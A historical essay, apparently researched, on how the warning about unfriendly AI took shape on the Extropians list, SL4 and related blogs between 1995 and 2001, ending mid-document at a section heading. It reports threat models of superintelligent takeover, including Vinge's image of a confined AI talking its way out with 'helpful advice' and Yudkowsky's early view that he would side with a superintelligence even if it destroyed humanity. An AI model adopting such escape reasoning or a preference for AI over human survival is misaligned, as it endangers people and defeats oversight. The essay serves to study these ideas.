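# The mailing lists and blogs that spread the warning about unfriendly AI, 1995–2009

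## The claim, the five venues and the surviving record

Between 1995 and 2009 a loose circle of programmers, economists, philosophers and science-fiction readers argued on the internet about what would happen once machines became more intelligent than people. Some of them came to hold the unfriendly-AI claim, which is that an AI much more capable than humans will destroy humanity or permanently disempower it unless its makers deliberately build it to do otherwise, and that no other danger matters as much. An "unfriendly" AI lacks what the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called Friendliness, meaning goals that are good for people and that stay good as the machine changes. It need not be hostile. Universities had little part in the argument, which ran through two email lists (the Extropians list and SL4), the blog Overcoming Bias, the long series of essays by Yudkowsky that readers came to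 call the Sequences, and LessWrong, a community blog that opened in 2009.

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, had no formal education after high school and joined these discussions as a teenager. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA, doubted that any machine would leap ahead as suddenly as Yudkowsky expected. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom joined the Extropians list in 1995 and became the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit founded in 2000, was built around Yudkowsky's work. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, its mission changed from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI.

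### The steps of the claim

The claim is a chain, and it helps to see the links apart:

1. Machines can surpass human intelligence.
2. A machine that does so could improve its own design, and quickly.
3. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
4. If such a machine has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to undo the mistake.
5. The danger therefore outranks the other existential risks, meaning the other ways in which humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its potential.

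A reader can reject the argument at any step. Some philosophers deny that a machine could think. Someone who expects thinking machines may also expect them to improve over decades, leaving time to correct errors. Even a reader who expects a sudden jump may believe that wisdom grows along with intellect. The final ranking compares AI with other dangers, so it also depends on how likely those are, but it does not require certainty. If a reader gives each of the first four steps a probability of 80 percent, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of all four is about 41 percent. That is well short of "will destroy humanity", but a reader who believed it would probably still put AI at the top of any list of dangers.

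The first two steps were thirty years old by 1995. The British statistician I. J. Good had set them out in a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever, and observed that such a machine could design better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Good did not write this as a warning. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", which is close to the opposite of the claim's last step.

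Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, gave the warning at a NASA symposium in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the world would fail. He quoted Good's remark that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he thought Good had not pursued these disturbing consequences.

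Vinge also argued that control would fail, which is most of the fourth step. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology (machinery built atom by atom), had proposed to confine superhuman machines physically or bind them with rules, and to examine their results before use. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters, and over some years of his or her own time the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. Vinge also doubted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a weaker machine, and competition would favour the unrestricted models. He thought competition would defeat a legal ban too, since someone else would build the machine first.

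Vinge said much less about a machine's goals. In his essay, physical extinction was "one possibility" and a universe full of benevolent gods was another. He mentioned Good's rule that one should treat one's inferiors as one would wish to be treated by one's superiors. The rule might give a superior mind a reason to be kind, but Vinge added that most of his friends did not believe in it. He offered no argument that a machine's goals would be bad by default. Not everyone took him seriously. The history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who placed Vinge "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", and grants that Rees had a point, since the ideas so far had neither a formal framework nor observations behind them. The people on the lists still had to find an argument about goals and a reason to rank AI above everything else.

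### Email lists, blogs and the five venues

An email list has a single address, and any message a subscriber sends there reaches all the others as ordinary mail. People subscribe by writing to the administrator or to the list's software. A reply keeps the old subject line with "Re:" in front, and the messages under one subject make up a thread. Subscribers who do not want dozens of separate messages can take a digest, which bundles them. Extropy Institute's *Extropians Digest V93 #0394* (1993) is a typical example, with 23 messages and about 70 kilobytes of text. Seven of the messages are about a game in which members traded shares in one another's reputations. The administrator moderates the list and can warn or remove people. In 1993 the Extropians also tried to reduce noise by rating posters and setting message quotas, without much success.

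Whether a mailing list leaves an archive depends on whether someone arranges for one at the start. If nobody does, the only copies are in subscribers' own mailboxes. The software of Darwin-L (1993), an academic list on the historical sciences, logged every message automatically, and the owner only had to trim the headers and delete error messages.

On a group blog, a few authors write posts, and many more people read them and reply in comments. Each post has a permanent link, so an author can make an argument in March and link to it in June when a later argument depends on it. This matters a good deal for an argument with five steps, because readers can go back to the earlier ones. Newcomers to an email list arrive mid-conversation and ask questions that were answered last year.

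The oldest of the venues belonged to the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation whose members thought that people should use technology to go beyond the present human limits of lifespan, body and mind. According to *The Extropian Creed*, it began with 50 copies of a magazine in 1988, and the founders added the email list in 1991, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. The philosopher Max More, the institute's president, credited Perry Metzger with starting the list and recalled that Metzger very soon turned it over to others (More, 1996, *Re: History/archive of list*). The programmer Hal Finney was on the list almost from the start, and dated his arrival to August 1991 (Finney, 1996, *Re: The Extropian Principles*). The board closed the institute in 2006 and declared its mission "essentially completed", according to an encyclopaedia entry at doc.surf, but the list continued.

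Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* gives dates to the day for the later venues. An early snapshot of Overcoming Bias lists 21 contributors, including Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Finney. A test version of LessWrong went live on 26 February 2009. Only administrators could post at first, but the site opened to other writers about a week later.

Some participants moved from one venue to the next. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Wei Dai posted to the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, to SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and to LessWrong from 2009. Dai also hosts copies of both mailing lists' archives.

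| Venue | Began | Founder | Who could post | Fate | Source for the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians list | 1991 | Perry Metzger | Subscribers; private until 1996 | Continued as extropy-chat | Finney, More |
| SL4 | 6 February 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Subscribers | Still drew posts in 2008; the archive survives in a mirror | Timelines Wiki |
| Overcoming Bias | November 2006 | Robin Hanson | Listed contributors; readers could comment | Became Hanson's own blog | Timelines Wiki |
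| The Sequences (essays on Overcoming Bias and early LessWrong) | 2006 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky alone; readers could comment | Supplied LessWrong's first stock of posts | Timelines Wiki |
| LessWrong | February 2009 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Administrators, then other users from March 2009 | Still running, on new software since 2017 | Timelines Wiki |

### What survives

The evidence for 1995 is thin, and members gave confusing accounts of why. The old Extropians list was private, and nobody could forward a message without its author's consent. Freeman (1996) explained in *History/archive of list* that a public archive would therefore need permission from "a ton of people", so anything of value on the old list was "essentially lost". More agreed that privacy had let people speak without fear that their words would get back to an employer. In *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*,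 More (1996) told another subscriber that there was no archive for the first five years, though a public one had started a couple of weeks earlier.

The matter came up again three years later, when Harvey Newstrom, an old member, wrote that the list had once admitted only paying members and that its early days "were not archived". Yudkowsky (1999), replying in *Re: Nextropians*, was appalled. He had thought the list began in 1996, and in capital letters he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. The same day More (1999), in a reply under the same heading, told him to relax. More said he had practically all of it since 1991 or 1992, and believed that at least a couple of others did too. His two statements are consistent if he meant a public archive in 1996 and his own files in 1999. So the early messages still existed in 1999, but in private hands and under a rule that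 made them awkward to publish.

Some of them reached the open web anyway, including the digest of July 1993 and *Extropians Digest* (1993) of 1 August. In the July digest, Hanson asked the list to name the biggest problems that coming technologies might bring. He offered twenty candidates to start with and wanted members to weigh the severity of the loss, the number of people affected, the probability and how soon the problem might arrive. "Insolent AI" is on his list, after upsets to the balance of power from nanotechnology and before ecological collapse. The other candidates include nuclear war, wars with aliens and igniting the sun. Rich Walker, who worked in robotics, answered that he worried about machines taking the jobs of some 90 percent of the workforce. AI has no special rank in this exchange, though one digest cannot represent a year of traffic.

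The record is far better from July 1996 onward. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* contains about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, and its maker later added extropy-chat, bringing the total to 256,000 messages over twenty years. A member of both lists explained there that the old one had technical trouble and restarted on a new platform with many of the same people. There is a gap of about a year and a half between the two archives, and most of the web links in the messages no longer work.

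Some of the recorded dates are also wrong. One monthly index in the archive, *Extropians By Subject*, lists 1,633 messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because the senders' own computers supplied the dates. In the July 1993 digest, a message dated June answers one dated July. Such errors are harmless for most purposes, but they can undermine a claim about who said something first.

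Private copies have filled some gaps in the record. In January 2002 Dan Clemmensen wrote on SL4 that his 1996 paper on routes to the Singularity was lost, but Broderick had kept a copy and posted it to the list (Broderick 2002, *Paths to the Singularity*). A LessWrong user, Deku-shrub, pieced together most of the institute's print magazine from 1988 to 1996.

The archived messages don't identify lurkers, who read the lists but never posted. On ordinary list software, only the administrator can see who subscribes, as the sign-up page for the Internet Society's *Internet-history* list shows. The 2,000 names in the Extropians archive are therefore only those of people who posted. Nobody can now tell from the messages how many others read an argument about AI there, or how many of them it persuaded.

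Memoirs might help with that, but most were written late, by people who knew how things turned out. Sandberg (2024) warns in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that his history will be neither unbiased nor complete. Other recollections are less cautious. In the Roots of Progress newsletter in 2023, a co-founder of the Extropy Institute stated as fact that Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin, which nobody has established. Hindsight can also mislead people reading the archive for the first time. In *A double feature on the Extropians*, the writer is "constantly surprised" at how much of today's discussion of AI and existential risk the list had already covered in 1996. That may well be right, but someone who searches 130,000 messages for early versions of a current idea will usually find a few, and they don't show how many subscribers at the time agreed, or even noticed.

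## The Extropians list, 1995–1998: superintelligence discussed mostly with hope

AI was one interest among several on the Extropians list. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, a set of stock answers for newcomers, recommends ten books on the basics, including Richard Dawkins on genes, Paul Churchland on the mind, Drexler on nanotechnology, David Friedman's argument for doing without government, and a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. According to the FAQ, most Extropians were libertarians who would "live and let live" with anyone who did not threaten force. They thought that progress depended on selection and that enforced equality would lead to stagnation.

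Some members hoped not to die. One of the two graduate students who started the Extropy Institute later spent a decade running the leading cryonics organisation, which freezes the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He recalled this in the Roots of Progress newsletter, where he also called the precautionary principle "disastrous". Predictions of catastrophe had a poor reputation among Extropians. The web page *Extropianism* presented the whole philosophy as an answer to the "doomsayers" of the 1960s and 1970s, and pointed out that the price of wheat had fallen for two centuries after Malthus predicted starvation. People who had seen such forecasts fail repeatedly were likely to be wary of a new one about machines.

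Members of the list had already met superintelligence in novels and popular science. Finney, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted in September 1998, said he first came across the Singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. In that book, technology had given people something like telepathy and they were merging into a group mind, and advanced AI did not seem to be the cause. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec expected robots with the competence of reptiles within a decade and robots that reason like humans within about half a century, when humanity would, depending on one's point of view, have "produced a worthy successor". *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces a Wikipedia list of notable members that includes Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

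Members' forecasts from 1995 have the same mood. *A double feature on the Extropians*, by Maxwell Tabarrok, reports that Drexler, the cryptographer Nick Szabo and five other Extropians estimated when people would have indefinite biological lifespans and when there would be "reproducing asteroid eaters". A person who expects to live for centuries if the right machines arrive in time has a strong reason to want them early.

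### "Staring into the Singularity"

Nobody on the list wanted superintelligence sooner than Yudkowsky did. On 18 November 1996, when he was seventeen, he announced two new web pages in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). In *Staring into the Singularity* he tried to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and why it was futile to discuss life after their arrival. He also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

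The best-known passage is a piece of arithmetic, which Hanson later quoted to the list in one of the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). Computer speed doubles about every two years while people with unchanging brains do the work. At that rate computers match human brains around 2035. Suppose that the computers then take over the research. They spend two years on the next doubling, after which they think twice as fast, so the following two years' worth of thought takes one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on. The times add up to

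2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and since the sum never passes four years however many doublings it contains, computing power "goes to infinity" at the end of the fourth year. Yudkowsky called this a pessimistic projection. It allowed only for faster thought, and he expected better thought as well.

### Thirty-four invitations and thirteen comments

By 1998 Hanson had heard many conversations about the Singularity and thought they got nowhere. He complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that they ranged too widely for anyone to stay on one topic long enough to examine it critically. So he set up a discussion of Vinge's version alone. He listed 34 people, including himself, and asked for comments on Vinge's writings. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians that each comment could run to 1,500 words, that Vinge would reply in writing,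 and that two weeks of open debate on the list would follow.

Thirteen of the 34 invitees sent comments: the novelists Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen, and Bostrom, Hanson, More, Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan. Good was invited but did not comment, and neither did Minsky, Moravec or Drexler.

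Several of the *comments on Vinge's Singularity* mention that a superintelligence might be bad for people. These may not be the list members' earliest messages on the subject, and they were written in response to Vinge, who had raised the possibility of human extinction in 1993. But they show how a group that had thought about superintelligence for years dealt with the possibility of harm when asked for its considered views.

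Bostrom came closest to the later argument. He wrote that a superintelligence would have such advanced technology that its values would determine what the world looked like. He saw no reason to suppose that a sufficiently intelligent being would "revolt" and adopt a worthier goal than its original one. That was at most a law of human psychology, which the machine might not share. Its sole purpose could quite well be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. This is the third step of the unfriendly-AI claim, that intelligence does not bring good goals with it, and the example is as stark as later ones. Yet Bostrom was not very alarmed, because he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build the park-bench machine. He wrote that unintended values "presuppose" a serious mistake, and that if nobody made one, the superintelligence would simply have its creators'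 values. He did not discuss how easy the mistake might be to make, which is where the claim that AI is dangerous by default would have to start.

Yudkowsky took the opposite view of intelligence and goals, and was much more open about the stakes. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity. He didn't know whether it would upgrade humans or "disassemble us for spare atoms", but if it came down to a choice, "I'm with Them". He could not work out what the ultimate good was, but he thought superintelligent beings would be better able to work it out, more likely to be moved by it and better equipped to bring it about. He concluded that the best thing a person could do in the meantime was to help create them. He believed that any sound objection to their plans would occur to them too, and they would change course. If they exterminated someone, he thought, they would have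 reasons that the victim would accept if upgraded to their level.

All of this assumes that moral questions have true answers that a clever enough mind can find. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if morality was arbitrary and depended on the observer, "I could be suicidally wrong". He went ahead because he put rational goals, even hypothetical ones, ahead of arbitrary ones.

He drew a theory of AI safety from the same premise, and it was nearly the opposite of his later one. He thought it was a hideously bad idea to program an AI with arbitrary goals. A machine told to serve humans might start counting robots as human, or interpret "serve" as "exterminate", and it would keep going even after its thinking had gone wrong. But if a machine's goals rested on logic alone, it would stop when its logic failed, because it would no longer have reasons to act. He listed nuclear war, runaway nanotechnology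 and "imposing arbitrary coercions on AIs" among the ways a species might die out before its Singularity. He thought a slow approach to the Singularity would leave a generation under threat of war fought with nanotechnology, which a quick approach through AI would avoid. He had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", and he described 2005 as a target date.

### Uploads, mergers and rivals

Other commentators had less exotic reasons for calm, such as the possibility that the first superintelligences would be people. Bostrom wrote that if programming a mind from scratch proved very hard, the first ones might be uploads, meaning human brains copied into computers and run at higher speed. Max More thought the most likely route was a closer integration of humans and machines, which could quickly become widespread. He looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself. In case he was wrong,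 he declared himself the "friend" of all computers and promised to treat them with the greatest respect.

Members of this libertarian list also took comfort in competition. Sandberg asked what it would take for a technology to give its first owner unlimited power over everyone else. There could be no defense against it, even a simple one like hiding. The owner would need to be far enough ahead to prevent any rival technology, able to detect attempts at one, and willing to use the power even though desperate groups might strike back irrationally. The United States had nuclear weapons first and did not gain that kind of power. Sandberg thought superintelligent AI was also unlikely to be dominant, because it would come out of much prior research, with early prototypes and competing groups. Chislenko hoped for something like a free market of minds and wanted research on the institutions that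 would support it.

Nielsen doubted that superintelligent machines would want to rule, and pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. He argued that humans and bacteria both have a fair claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly don't compete for the same things, and that AIs might likewise fill a niche in which people had no interest. Brin went further and treated the Singularity as the way out of danger. He warned that weapons of mass destruction were spreading to ever smaller groups, and that without a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom "we're all doomed".

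These arguments are reasonable, but they address somewhat different worries. If Sandberg was right about his conditions, one AI or its owner would be unlikely to control the world, though ordinary people might still do badly among many competing superintelligences. Both arguments also depend heavily on how fast AI improves. Merging would take time, and people could not keep pace with a machine that went from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks. Sandberg's competing groups would need time too.

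Max More argued against the idea of a sudden jump. Speeding up a dog's mind wouldn't enable it to play chess, as Vinge himself had observed, and a sped-up human mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Humans had long had human-level intelligence without raising themselves to a higher level, and More saw no reason why AIs should do better. Even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", over years, decades or even centuries.

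### Vinge's reply and the open debate

Vinge answered all thirteen and reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. This was a weaker claim than the one in his 1993 essay, which described a wall across the future. He found it increasingly plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. He also described a future in which none of this happens because every attempt to build very large software systems fails.

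He was the most worried person in the exchange about danger. He told Brin that nothing in his idea of the Singularity ruled out "side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". He hoped for a soft takeoff, his term for a gradual transition, which he thought would be much safer than a sudden or hard one. He also imagined two states racing to build military superintelligences, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good, and each taking bigger risks as the race neared its final hours. "That might be a real extinction event," he wrote. This danger comes from haste and rivalry, so it counts against Yudkowsky's advice to go as fast as possible and is at least awkward for anyone who thinks competition brings safety. He replied to Yudkowsky that he felt great emotional resonance with the comment and therefore had to be careful, because the argument that something is both good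 and inevitable had driven many successful ideologies, true or not.

The open debate ran from 6 to 19 September. In *Singularity discussion has begun*, Hanson (1998) asked people to settle on a few central issues, state their claims clearly before arguing about them, and offer evidence instead of declaring their beliefs. He thought the central issue was timing. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might appear and transform the world within a billion years, whereas Vinge predicted that it would appear within decades and transform the world within a few years after that. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster. He objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of the human brain, and that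 computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century with little effect on growth.

Finney replied in the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total brainpower to matter, but would dominate it in a few decades. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument. He said that if total computing power kept growing at its present rate even after it dominated the economy, the result would be a doubling about every two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

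Others on the list saw the Singularity differently. Sullivan suggested that it had already happened, since companies and markets routinely make things that no single person can understand. Mike Lorrey thought it would never happen, because people who become more intelligent also see further ahead, so the horizon would always stay ahead of them. On 16 September Vinge posted again, saying that he liked to speculate about many scenarios and did not mean to limit what the world after superintelligence could look like. He ranked a few scenarios, starting with a "very hard takeoff" through finely distributed computer systems, followed by no Singularity at all because software proves too hard for its makers.

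Hanson answered, "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge had a concept and analysis specific enough to hold people's attention. As far as he could now tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhumans, and was unwilling to elaborate on or defend his dramatic opinions about when and how fast. Two days later Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, ending with the verse "And they are still debating." In it, the Singularity reveals itself to each man "after the profession of he who saw it". Vinge the mathematician sees broken models, Hanson the economist sees a rapid but knowable pace, and Yudkowsky, who loves intelligence, exalts the Singularity above all things.

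### Hanson asks Yudkowsky for an argument

The most substantial part of the fortnight was a side argument about how a "seed AI" would develop. Yudkowsky had designed one on paper, a program that would understand and improve its own design, and had posted parts of the analysis to the list. He expected it to improve in sharp jumps separated by bottlenecks. He reasoned that the process would run away if each gain in intelligence made the program efficient enough to find the next, and would otherwise stall. He thought steady, moderate improvement was unlikely. Asked what supported this, if not a comparison with other cases of growing intelligence, he answered that he had designed the program and was saying how he thought it would work.

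Hanson's main objection, already in his written comment, was that people usually make the easiest improvements first. If an engineer repeatedly made himself 1 percent smarter and the task stayed equally hard, each round would take less time than the one before, and his intelligence would reach infinity at a finite date. But schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the returns to further schooling eventually fall. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Better computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up because their design tasks had also become harder.

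On 10 September Hanson (1998, *Singularity*) added an argument from the history of AI. If a few great insights accounted for most of the field's progress, he argued, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He considered this plainly false and concluded that most of the knowledge must lie in many small insights that take years to learn. Yudkowsky's favourite example of a breakthrough was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could improve its own rules of thumb. Lenat had concluded that most of the big wins were behind him and had gone on to Cyc, a project to collect common-sense knowledge piece by piece.

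"Lenat's wrong", Yudkowsky replied the same day, adding that Cyc had failed at all its major goals. He then wrote the short page, with a sentence each for EURISKO, neural networks and three other systems. He also summarized general relativity in two sentences and remarked that understanding them takes years, to show that a big insight can be hard to absorb. But this example somewhat supports Hanson's point that most of the work is in the years of absorbing the insight.

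They also disagreed about the human past. Yudkowsky pointed to the Cro-Magnons as a sudden leap after ages of stability. Hanson replied that such events had changed the rate of growth, not the level, since the number of Cro-Magnons did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. He accepted that growth might speed up again but rejected the idea of "AI gods in a few weeks". Earlier that summer, Hanson (1998) had argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in about 150 years.

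Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because evolution had made humans smarter, and smarter humans had then improved their culture, but human intelligence had not redesigned itself, as a seed AI would. He expressed the difference as an equation, y′ = P(y), where y is the AI's ability and the rate of improvement y′ depends on that ability rather than on an outside process. The equation helps, but the outcome depends on P. If P(y) grows in proportion to y, the AI improves exponentially, like money at compound interest. If it grows with the square of y, as it does for Hanson's imaginary engineer, ability becomes infinite at a finite date. If the easy improvements run out quickly enough, growth becomes very slow. Neither man had a measurement of P. Yudkowsky said he would bet all his worldly possessions that a real AI would not follow the equation, which he offered only to expose the flaws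 in other people's analogies.

The next day they disagreed about what the debate was about. Hanson wanted to examine Vinge's concept, to avoid one "that becomes all things to all people". He would have settled for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky answered that the Singularity was an event that happens to a civilisation, which Vinge had noticed rather than invented, and wrote, "I'm asking about *Earth's* Singularity." He thought Vinge's version was too abstract to test and that only a specific AI design could be debated.

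Hanson tried once more on 17 September. Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend explosive growth, by which he meant a sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy, and he asked for the best argument. He also asked which processes Yudkowsky would accept as relevant analogies, and offered him a choice:

- the evolution of the biosphere, or the domestication of animals
- recent world economic growth, the growth of cities, or companies adapting to new environments
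- learning by humans, animals or particular computer programs
- progress in science, in AI research or in computer hardware

If the answer was none and the case was all theory, could he state the theory concisely, and what evidence could support it?

Yudkowsky wrote, "None, of course". He saw no need to reason from analogies, and rejected those that favoured the Singularity along with the rest. He said that he neither knew nor cared about economic growth. He hypothesised that an intelligence about five times the human level would move very quickly to nanotechnology and to billions of times human intelligence. The reasons for believing this, he said, were "accessible only through technical knowledge". He took Drexler's word for the nanotechnology, and named Drexler and Moravec as people who shared his view.

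Hanson replied that he had enough technical background to follow whatever reasons Yudkowsky might give. He had skimmed many of Yudkowsky's web pages and found hardly any analysis of speeds. He said that "rapidly", "short time" and "self-sustaining" needed definitions, as did "a billion times human power", since machines already beat people by that much at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income it could earn. He also asked why, if so many people agreed about explosive growth, he could find no coherent analysis in its favour that had been through editorial review. Yudkowsky answered that he had defined the terms in his posts to the list, but he named no reviewed publication.

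In the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Hanson criticized the arithmetic in *Staring into the Singularity*, which was the nearest thing to an argument he could find. He argued that if the speed of hardware progress depends on all the thinking in the world, it should have risen as the population tripled after 1930, but it had not. If it depends on the thinking that goes into hardware research, then doubling the number of researchers next year should halve the doubling time, and nobody expected that. Sullivan objected to the premise that unenhanced minds had done the work so far, since engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this would make progress exponential, but not why it would make it explosive. Yudkowsky did not defend the passage as a technical argument. He said he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and that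 it did not describe a plausible situation.

The two men had not agreed on a measure of intelligence or on what would count as evidence, and they would take up the same question again in 2008. In his message of 17 September, Yudkowsky listed outcomes that his theory could not rule out, including the obliteration of humanity by a superintelligence. He wrote that years earlier he had had "proofs" that some such outcomes were impossible, but had since refuted them. He was not yet deterred. The next day, in his reply on Moore's law, he told the list that with a Manhattan Project behind him and enough computing power, he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

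## From hastening the Singularity to Friendly AI, 1999–2001

On 5 April 1999, less than seven months after the Vinge debate, Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, tried to recruit Extropians to a new email list for Singularitarians, his name for people who wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He set the launch for 11 April. His charter for the list gives the date as Sunday 11 March, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* repeats the March date. But in 1999, 11 March was a Thursday and 11 April a Sunday, so March is almost certainly a slip.

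Yudkowsky had heard three complaints about the Extropians list: members rarely discussed what to do now, none of those talking had the resources to do anything, and too many of the posts were poor. He proposed to fix this by selecting the members. He wanted to attract internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers, "not just enthusiastic but poor Singularitarians with a lot of spare time". People could join if they had time, brains, influence or money to contribute. He said openly that the standards would be neither independent nor fair, because they would follow supply and demand. Because Singularitarians had plenty of brains but little money, he would relax the requirement of dedication enough to admit "any random millionaire who thinks s/he 'might' be interested".

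Everyone else had to apply. Applicants could send Yudkowsky a proposed first post, or a link showing why he should be begging them to join. Otherwise, he asked how long they had known about the Singularity, what skills or resources they would bring, and which known Singularitarians or Extropians could vouch for them. He feared a "nightmare scenario" in which enthusiastic idiots arrived early with badly spelled, impractical proposals and drove the serious people away.

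He also limited argument among the members he let in. Most posts were to be announcements. A member could publish an opinion as an article, another could respond, and the author could answer, but the exchange had to stop there. Anyone who wanted to continue could move to the Extropians list or wait at least a week and write a new article of equal quality. Members could hold votes, but needed 80 percent support before claiming to speak for Singularitarians in general.

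The charter excluded discussion of philosophy, ethics, morality and whether a future was desirable in principle, though members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action. Yudkowsky called the excluded questions "entirely legitimate" and referred them to the Extropians list. The most important objection, that a superintelligence might be bad for humanity, was therefore hard to raise on a list whose members had already agreed to build one quickly.

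### The dispute over joining the Extropians list

In November 2000 the Extropy Institute began requiring people who joined its mailing list to supply a telephone number, a fixed residence and an email address. Yudkowsky was among those who objected. E. Shaun Russell, the institute's operations officer, blamed recent abuses such as personal attacks. He was replying to an annoyed subscriber who had only been trying to switch from the digest to ordinary delivery and had waited a month for an answer.

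On 3 November, Yudkowsky wrote, "I think it's going to kill the mailing list". He said the list was useful mainly as a "de facto major rendezvous point for futurists", the first reason he was still on it. He wanted moderators who were more willing to use their powers, and he proposed that they check the first five messages from each new poster instead of asking for physical addresses. Brian Atkins, who by then was running an organisation with him, objected that a troublemaker could send five innocuous messages and then start flaming, or return with another free email account five minutes after being expelled.

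Max More called the measure temporary and said the institute had already dropped the request for an address. It still wanted a real name and a telephone number that it could check, but members could post under pseudonyms. Many people on the waiting list had complied within a day. Amara Graps added that the institute owned the list and could run it as it wished. BillK suggested that newcomers read for a month without posting, then post through a moderator for another month. Julian Assange, who founded WikiLeaks six years later, ran several busy lists himself. In *Approval Procedure*, Assange (2000) argued that demanding identification meant demanding the power to retaliate, and that More should simply moderate. He had stopped reading the full list long before and was reading a filtered version that another member produced.

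Yudkowsky's two positions can be reconciled. He wanted a small workshop and also a large, open place where its future members could turn up. His charter relied on the Extropians list as a source of references for applicants and a place to send people who wanted to argue. He had also just found his two co-founders there.

### The Singularity Institute

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted a long strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), to the Singularitarian list, the Extropians list and a third list for transhumanists. The plan described the technologies and actions needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought secrecy might be needed near the end. He wrote that keeping the Singularity quiet might be a challenge, but he thought it was possible and expected guidance from a transhuman mind. John Grigg quoted this passage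 when congratulating him. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) predicted "a madhouse" if the Singularity took place in public and lasted longer than a few milliseconds.

Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, had met Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. He came close to being the "vaguely altruistic Internet tycoon" whom Yudkowsky had hoped to find in 1999. After long discussions, he, Yudkowsky and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in late July 2000 (on 27 July, according to Timelines Wiki). The Atkinses provided the money.

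Sabine Atkins introduced herself to the Extropians list in September 2000, in *Introducing another Atkins* (Atkins, 2000). She was thirty and came from Fürth in Bavaria. She had subscribed at the end of 1998, met her husband on the list and moved to the United States in July. Apart from a few posts under her maiden name, she had only lurked. Yet she was one of the three founders of the list's most consequential offshoot, so judging the list's influence by its busiest posters would overlook her.

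The new institute's stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In an exchange that Brian Atkins quoted on 3 September, Natasha Vita-More asked whether the institute meant to research the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He told her that the founders had refined their analysis until they knew this course was significantly more promising than any other, and that time was valuable. Parts of the January plan were already out of date. Yudkowsky now thought he might not need to start a whole AI industry, and the institute no longer planned to develop its program as open source.

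### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

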